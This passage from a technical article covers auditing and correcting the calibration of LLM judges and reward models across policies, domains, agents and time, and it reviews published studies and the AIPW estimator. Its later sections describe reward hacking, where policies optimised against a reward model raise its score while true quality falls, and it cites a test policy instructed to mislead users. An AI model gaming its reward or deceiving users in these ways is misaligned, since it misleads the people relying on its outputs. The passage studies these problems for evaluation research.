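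Neither version covers domains outside the six. *Elements of External Validity* extends conclusions to untested cases by assuming that they fall within the range of the tested ones. If the mean residual for German lies between the lowest and highest of the six, and all six are within the margin, then German is too. If only five are within the margin, German could still fall outside it, because its mean residual could be close to that of the sixth.

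The study applies this idea to an experiment in Miami, in which canvassers' conversations with voters increased support for a law against discrimination. To judge whether the effect would survive a hostile advertising campaign, it uses support measured before voters saw an attack ad, right after, and in a later survey. It argues that the effects on the first two measures probably bracket the effect during a real campaign. The partial conjunction test showed a positive effect on all three measures. After the researchers reweighted the sample to represent all the county's registered voters, the estimates were still positive but no longer significant at any r.

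### Reporting a partial test and choosing the next labels

A report on a partial test should list every domain the claim covers, including those without labels, with its share of traffic, number of labels and result. The statement "f passed in all tested domains" leaves out the 30% of traffic that nobody tested. The shop could instead write that the mean residual is within 0.05 of zero for parcels, returns and billing, that German and warranty replies are untested, and that the overall average is between 0.42 and 0.72 without further assumptions. It can then add the narrower ranges and the assumption each one requires.

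Landesberg and Narayan similarly recommend that when a policy's scores fall outside the labelled range, teams withhold its average and report rankings and bounds until new labels fill the gap. Reporting bounds is sound, but rankings need more caution because an unknown error in the unlabelled part can also change the order.

To narrow the range for the overall average, the next labels should come from the domains that have none. Sixteen random replies from the unlabelled 30% would give a 95% interval of about ±0.13 for the mean residual there, if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25 and aren't too skewed. That adds only ±0.04 of uncertainty to the overall average, so 16 labels would cut the width of the range from 0.30 to 0.08. A thousand more labels for parcels would hardly narrow the range. If the shop can hire only one new specialist, a German-speaking rater would narrow it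 more than a lawyer would, because German has twice the traffic. The lawyer may still be the better choice if a bad answer about a warranty could end in court.

For continuing audits, Ameur and colleagues recommend drawing replies at random from all traffic, with a minimum selection probability for each reply so that every domain continues to be sampled. Above that minimum, the ideal plan is to label more of the replies whose outcomes are hard to predict. In their simulations, uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the ideal plan. With 20,000 episodes, a two-stage plan that had to learn the best allocation was no better than uniform sampling.

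If the shop expects to add new domains, it should spread its labels over more domains. Auditing twelve domains with 50 labels each shows much more about how f varies across domains than auditing three with 200 each. If the shop can't choose the twelve at random, it should at least include the ones where it expects f to do worst.

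## What have published tests found, and which repairs worked?

Landesberg and Narayan ran the mean residual test on eight policies, four in chat and four in programming, and three of the eight failed. Other researchers have measured similar errors across domains and agents, mostly with different statistics. Nobody appears to have published results of the test for successive time periods.

### Eight policies

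Landesberg and Narayan's chat study used 4,961 prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the base policy and GPT-5 as the oracle. The programming study used short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, with GPT-4o as the base policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Study | Policy tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Base model and prompt, new random seed | Pass |
| Chat | Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Pass |
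| Chat | Base model, told to imagine parallel universes and pick the best reply | Pass |
| Chat | Told to confuse and mislead the user | Fail, −0.31 (p < 0.001) |
| Code | GPT-4o, expert prompt (87.2% of programs correct) | Pass |
| Code | GPT-4o, minimal prompt (87.4%) | Pass |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini (80.9%) | Fail, −0.065 (p = 0.006) |
| Code | Deliberately buggy (56.0%) | Fail, −0.280 (p < 0.001) |

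With four policies in each study, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0125, so the result for GPT-4o-mini remains significant after the correction, but only narrowly. The data are 974 attempts at only 257 problems. The standard error of about 0.024 is roughly what 260 independent pass-or-fail labels would give, so the test can't have been run as if all 974 attempts were independent. But if it left out a design effect of just 1.2, the correct p-value would be 0.012, just under the cut-off.

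Three of the five passes are weak evidence that the calibration holds across policies. The chat policy with a new seed is the base policy run again, so its pass shows only that the test raised no false alarm. The two programming policies that passed were GPT-4o with other prompts, and their success rates were within 0.2 percentage points of the base policy's. For the other two, the larger Llama model and the parallel-universes prompt, there is separate evidence that f was nearly right. Excluding the misleading policy, the estimated averages in the chat study were typically off by about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the raw judge scores.

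The failing policy in the chat study was an extreme case: an assistant told to mislead people, which no team would consider launching. The study has no failing chat policy with an error of 0.02 to 0.05, the size that matters when choosing between two serious candidates.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o-mini's failure to the model judging its own code. A simpler explanation, that the judge could barely tell working code from broken code, fits the results equally well. Its Youden's J on code was about 0.05. A judge that couldn't tell them apart at all would make f predict the base policy's average for every policy, and f did predict that average for GPT-4o-mini. For the buggy policy, the true success rate was 0.314 below the base policy's, but the average prediction was only 0.034 below. To show self-preference, the study would have needed a second judge, or another model with the same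 success rate as GPT-4o-mini.

Using GPT-5 as the oracle also limits the chat results. The documentation for *CJE* now describes the work as a model-reference study, not human validation. It adds an analysis of HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians graded 29,511 pairs of a response and a grading criterion. Before calibration, the judges were overconfident by 24.5 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 13.0 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). After calibration on 5% of the labels, the estimates were within about two points of the physicians' average. This is encouraging, but it comes from one retrospective run on a single pool of responses and doesn't test whether the calibration holds for a new policy.

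### Eight domains

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, by Afrin and Shihab, covers 1,176 transfers. Each transfer takes a calibration function fitted for one judge in one domain and applies it in another domain. Eight small judges and eight domains give 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. The remaining 448 repeat the first set with answers from a second model.

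The outcome was the Brier score, the average squared residual. It equals the squared mean residual plus the variance of the residuals, so it can be high even when mean transport holds. In the study, a transfer counts as harmful if the calibrated predictions have a higher Brier score than the raw judge scores. The table shows the first 448 transfers, where the raw scores averaged 0.414.

| Calibration method | Labels from the new domain | Change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
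|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other domains pooled | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number, and Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept. The study's main comparison is between temperature scaling with 16 new labels, which had a harm rate of 9%, and a transferred Platt function, which had a harm rate of 34%, so the two differ in method as well as labels. Within each method, new labels reduced the harm rate from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling and from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling. The intervals are wide, running from 0% to 24% for the 9% figure.

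Temperature scaling probably worked well in large part because the judges were poor. Predicting 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the raw score of 0.414. A large temperature pushes every prediction towards 0.5, and the best method in the table scored 0.243, barely better than always predicting 0.5. That constant prediction has a mean residual of zero only in domains where half the answers are correct.

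The results are clearer for better judges. For the four larger ones, whose raw Brier score was 0.299, transferred Platt scaling was harmful in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 new labels lowered the score to about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, and none of its 56 transfers were harmful when the calibration function was fitted to new labels. When a judge's raw scores are already good, a transferred calibration has less error to correct and can more easily make the scores worse, though one frontier judge isn't enough to establish a trend.

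The difference in accuracy between two domains predicts the harm from a transfer poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. Using the same labels to compute both the accuracy difference and the harm would have inflated the correlation to 0.44. The raw judge's Brier score on the 16 new labels predicted the harm better for both sets of answers.

### Agents

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a program that monitors a coding agent and stops the run once it predicts success or failure with at least 95% probability. The program learns from some agents' runs and then predicts the outcomes of other agents' runs. Cao measured the average stated probability minus the share of predictions that came true, which is the mean residual with its sign reversed. The main data were 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 software tasks.

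With nine models for training and one held out, the mean residual over all predictions of success was −0.02, but for GPT-5 mini it was −0.19. The program was about 97% sure of success in 235 of that model's runs, but 78% of those runs succeeded. Part of the error arose because GPT-5 mini succeeds less often than the models the program had learned from. Adjusting for this, which requires knowing the held-out model's true success rate, left an error of −0.14. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had an adjusted error of −0.11.

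Cao found no sign that such errors are widespread. When one program trained on eight models scored the other two, the adjusted errors typically differed by 0.02 for predictions of success and 0.04 for predictions of failure, below the preset threshold of 0.05. The two large errors persisted when Cao varied the training models, tasks and stopping thresholds. But he had picked them from 20 combinations using the same runs, so these checks do not independently confirm them. On a second benchmark, the program never reached the confidence needed to predict a success for GPT-5 mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the criterion for persistence. If failures are confined to a few agents, an average over all agents will hide them, so each important agent needs its own audit.

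Ameur and colleagues examined a different kind of calibration, which corrects an agent's judged success rate p for the judge's known error rates. Let s₀ be the share of successes the judge accepts and t₀ the share of failures it rejects, both measured on calibration data. The corrected rate is (p + t₀ − 1)/(s₀ + t₀ − 1). If the judge's rates are s and t on a new agent with a true success rate of θ, the corrected rate is off by

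[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of successes and rejects 90% of failures in the calibration data, but accepts only 60% of a new agent's successes because that agent takes longer routes. With θ = 0.5, the error is 0.5 × (−0.2)/0.7 ≈ −0.14. Such a drop in acceptance is plausible. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of expert-labelled web agents in which three judges accepted 84–88% of successes on the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, because long runs differ in other ways.

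They then simulated four agents on partly synthetic data. Even with s₀ and t₀ known exactly, the corrected rate was off by as much as 0.245, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. Ranking the agents by corrected rate never put all four in the right order in 250 runs. The judge did not see the agents' names, so hiding names is not enough to make its error rates carry over from one agent to another.

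### Successive periods

Early documentation for Landesberg and Narayan's software suggests checking "this week's data" with 40 to 60 labels, but they report no results from doing so.

The closest published record comes from Netflix. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) followed a judge that checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week for five weeks, at least three people rated each of about 300 texts. The judge passed if its agreement with the majority was no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. It passed every week, including on new titles.

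The standard can be lenient. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 80% of the bad texts, their average is 88% and the limit is about 73%. Agreement can also stay constant while calibration fails, for example when only the share of good replies changes. Netflix already collects enough labels for a weekly residual test. With 300 random pass-or-fail labels, the interval would be roughly ±0.04. The test would have to weight the residuals because the weekly sample favors new titles and is stratified by the judge's decision.

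Other studies induce the change deliberately. *PromptOps* (2026) does this for judge drift, which it defines as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human evaluation as the cases change. It also warns that rewriting the judge's prompt to fix known mistakes can introduce errors in cases the judge used to handle well. Zhang and Yang held the cases fixed and changed the judge. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 research proposals chosen as anchors, but by 0.73 on a larger pool. Shifting scores by the amount seen on the anchors would have left more than a third of the change in the larger pool uncorrected. These experiments show that drift can happen and how much a judge update can change scores, but not how often a calibration goes wrong over an ordinary six months.

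### Reward models under optimisation

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict well on the responses used to fit it and still predict poorly on those of a policy trained to maximise its score.

In the best-known experiment, Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the score from the optimised reward model kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation by the gap between the two scores, which on a common scale is the mean residual with its sign reversed. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this gap grows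 predictably with the strength of optimisation. These results are the best evidence that mean transport fails systematically under training, but the standard was again a model, and nobody tested the null hypothesis at each checkpoint.

A reward model may pass a test early in training and fail later. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that when a reward model is wrong only about the best responses, results look acceptable under light optimisation but collapse under stronger optimisation. Suppose the quality of the base policy's replies is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right up to 0.9 but reverses the order above that, so a reply worth 0.9 gets 1.0 and a reply worth 1.0 gets 0.9. The mean residual (quality minus reward) is zero for the base policy and for a policy that produces only replies with a reward above 0.9, because the errors cancel. A policy that produces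 only replies with a reward above 0.99 has an average reward of 0.995 and an average quality of 0.905, so its mean residual is −0.09. Audits of training checkpoints should therefore check the highest predictions separately.

One possible repair is to give more weight to old labelled responses that the new policy is likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model this way during training and reports a higher final reward without new labels. But when Landesberg and Narayan reweighted logged responses to evaluate finished policies, they ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about chance level, even after stabilising the weights. The base policy had rarely written replies typical of the new policies, and the probabilities used to calculate the weights were unreliable. Weighting is more promising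 when the new policy differs only slightly from the base policy than when it is a different model.

### Correcting the average

The simplest repair after a failed audit is to add the mean residual to the average prediction. This intercept correction leaves f unchanged, so it doesn't fix the errors on individual replies, and it becomes outdated if the mix of replies changes. Landesberg and Narayan mention the correction but prefer to refit f or withhold the average.

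Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) generalises this correction to samples in which some replies were more likely to get a label than others. For a group of N scored replies, let Rᵢ be 1 if reply i has a label and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be its known probability of getting one. The estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [f(Sᵢ, Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/pᵢ) × (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ, Xᵢ))].

Every reply contributes its prediction, and each labelled reply also contributes its residual, scaled up to represent similar replies without labels. Suppose the shop has 1,000 replies and gives each a 10% chance of being labelled. If this yields 100 labels with a mean residual of −0.06, the scaled residuals add 10 × 100 × (−0.06)/1,000 = −0.06, the same as the intercept correction.

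The estimate is unbiased even if f is badly wrong. Rᵢ/pᵢ averages 1 over repeated random draws, so the expected contribution of each reply is f + (Y − f) = Y. This requires random labelling with known, nonzero probabilities, and a prediction for each reply that doesn't use that reply's label. The labels must also come from the group being evaluated, because labels from the base policy alone would give a correction close to zero, however wrong f was for the new version.

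A good f makes the combined estimate more precise. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the residuals 0.20, the standard error in this example is about 0.022, compared with 0.030 for the average of the 100 labels alone. Without f, the shop would need nearly 190 labels to get the same precision. A useless f does not reduce the number of labels needed.

In the four-agent simulation, AIPW's largest bias was below 0.003, compared with 0.245 for the transferred correction. AIPW's intervals contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation with 48 types of run, labelling a random 12% of the target episodes kept the average error at about 0.02. Correcting each type with error rates from older labels gave an average error of 0.188 with 600 older labels and 0.077 with 4,800. AIPW's low bias was expected because the simulation met its assumptions, including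 error-free human labels, so the comparison mainly shows how badly the alternatives did.

Adding judges is a poor substitute for labels. Ameur and colleagues show that the error rates of three judges can be estimated without labels if their mistakes are independent. As the simulated judges' mistakes became more correlated, the average error of the label-free estimates rose from 0.009 to 0.034, while that of augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) with a 10% audit stayed below 0.01.

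### Refitting f or withholding the average

Refitting suits a team that uses individual predictions, for example to decide which replies a person should check. The new function has to be simple when there are few labels, which is one reason temperature scaling, with its single parameter, did well on 16 labels. Isotonic regression becomes practical with several hundred.

Refitting can't restore information that the scores have lost. Zhang and Yang found that a new judge may shift all scores, reorder the items or stop distinguishing between them. They recommend recalibrating after a shift, rescoring everything after a reordering, and not using a judge that no longer distinguishes between items. For the Qwen update, which was mostly a shift, a straight-line conversion fitted to 40 or more proposals removed about 80% of the average difference between the two versions' scores, but less than 8%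 of the variation in that difference across proposals. For the Gemma update, which changed the order, even a conversion fitted to 80 proposals usually removed less than two thirds of the average difference.

The error-rate formula above is a better repair than f when the share of good replies has changed but the judge's error rates have not. In the experiment by Landesberg and Narayan where f was off by up to 0.14, the formula was off by less than 0.007 on average. When nothing had changed, the formula was less precise than f, with a typical error of 0.032 against 0.009. The agent simulations cover the case where the error rates themselves change.

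Better predictions can also lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a system accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5 and abstained on the rest, with a fixed penalty for each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that refits f should choose its thresholds again.

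When there are too few labels for any of these repairs, the fallback is to withhold the average, a step *CJE* calls REFUSE-LEVEL. This keeps a wrong number out of a report, but the team doesn't get the figure it wanted.

### Test or correct?

Labels that are good enough to test f could correct the estimate instead. If the shop has 100 random labels from the new version, AIPW gives it an unbiased average with an interval, even if f is wrong for that version. The shop then doesn't need to test f on the same labels, and if it does, it may be tempted to apply the correction only after some test results, which causes the pre-test bias described earlier. The advice in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* to use labels for recalibration follows the same logic.

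Defenders of the test can reply that the shop wants to reuse f, not make a one-off correction. Evidence that f holds supports using it to score next month's replies, or the next 30 versions of the shop's prompt, without labelling each batch. Landesberg and Narayan had this purpose in mind. In their chat study, using GPT-5 to grade five policies' responses to 5,000 prompts would cost $55.00, while one shared calibration with 250 labels cost $4.05, including the judge. These figures exclude audits. At the same prices, 200 further labels for each of the four other policies would add about $1.76, so labelling every policy would still cost far less than $55. With human labels at, say, $2 each, those 800 labels would add $1,600 to a cost of about $500, and reuse would matter much more.

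The reply is right about the goal but overstates what a test adds. A corrected average prediction can also be reused next month, and it depends on the same assumption, that the mean residual changes little.

Leaving f alone is more accurate in one case, when the true mean residual is smaller, in either direction, than the standard error of the correction. A correction based on 100 labels with a standard deviation of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.02, so correcting a smaller residual adds more error, on average, than it removes. If audits of many similar policies show that residuals are usually this small, the shop could reasonably skip the labels for the next minor prompt edit.

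The *CJE* documentation sensibly advises teams with only a few policies to label a random sample from each, and teams with many policies to pool their labels and audit the reuse. For any policy with random labels, a team can report the corrected average and use the same residuals to judge whether a similar policy needs labels.
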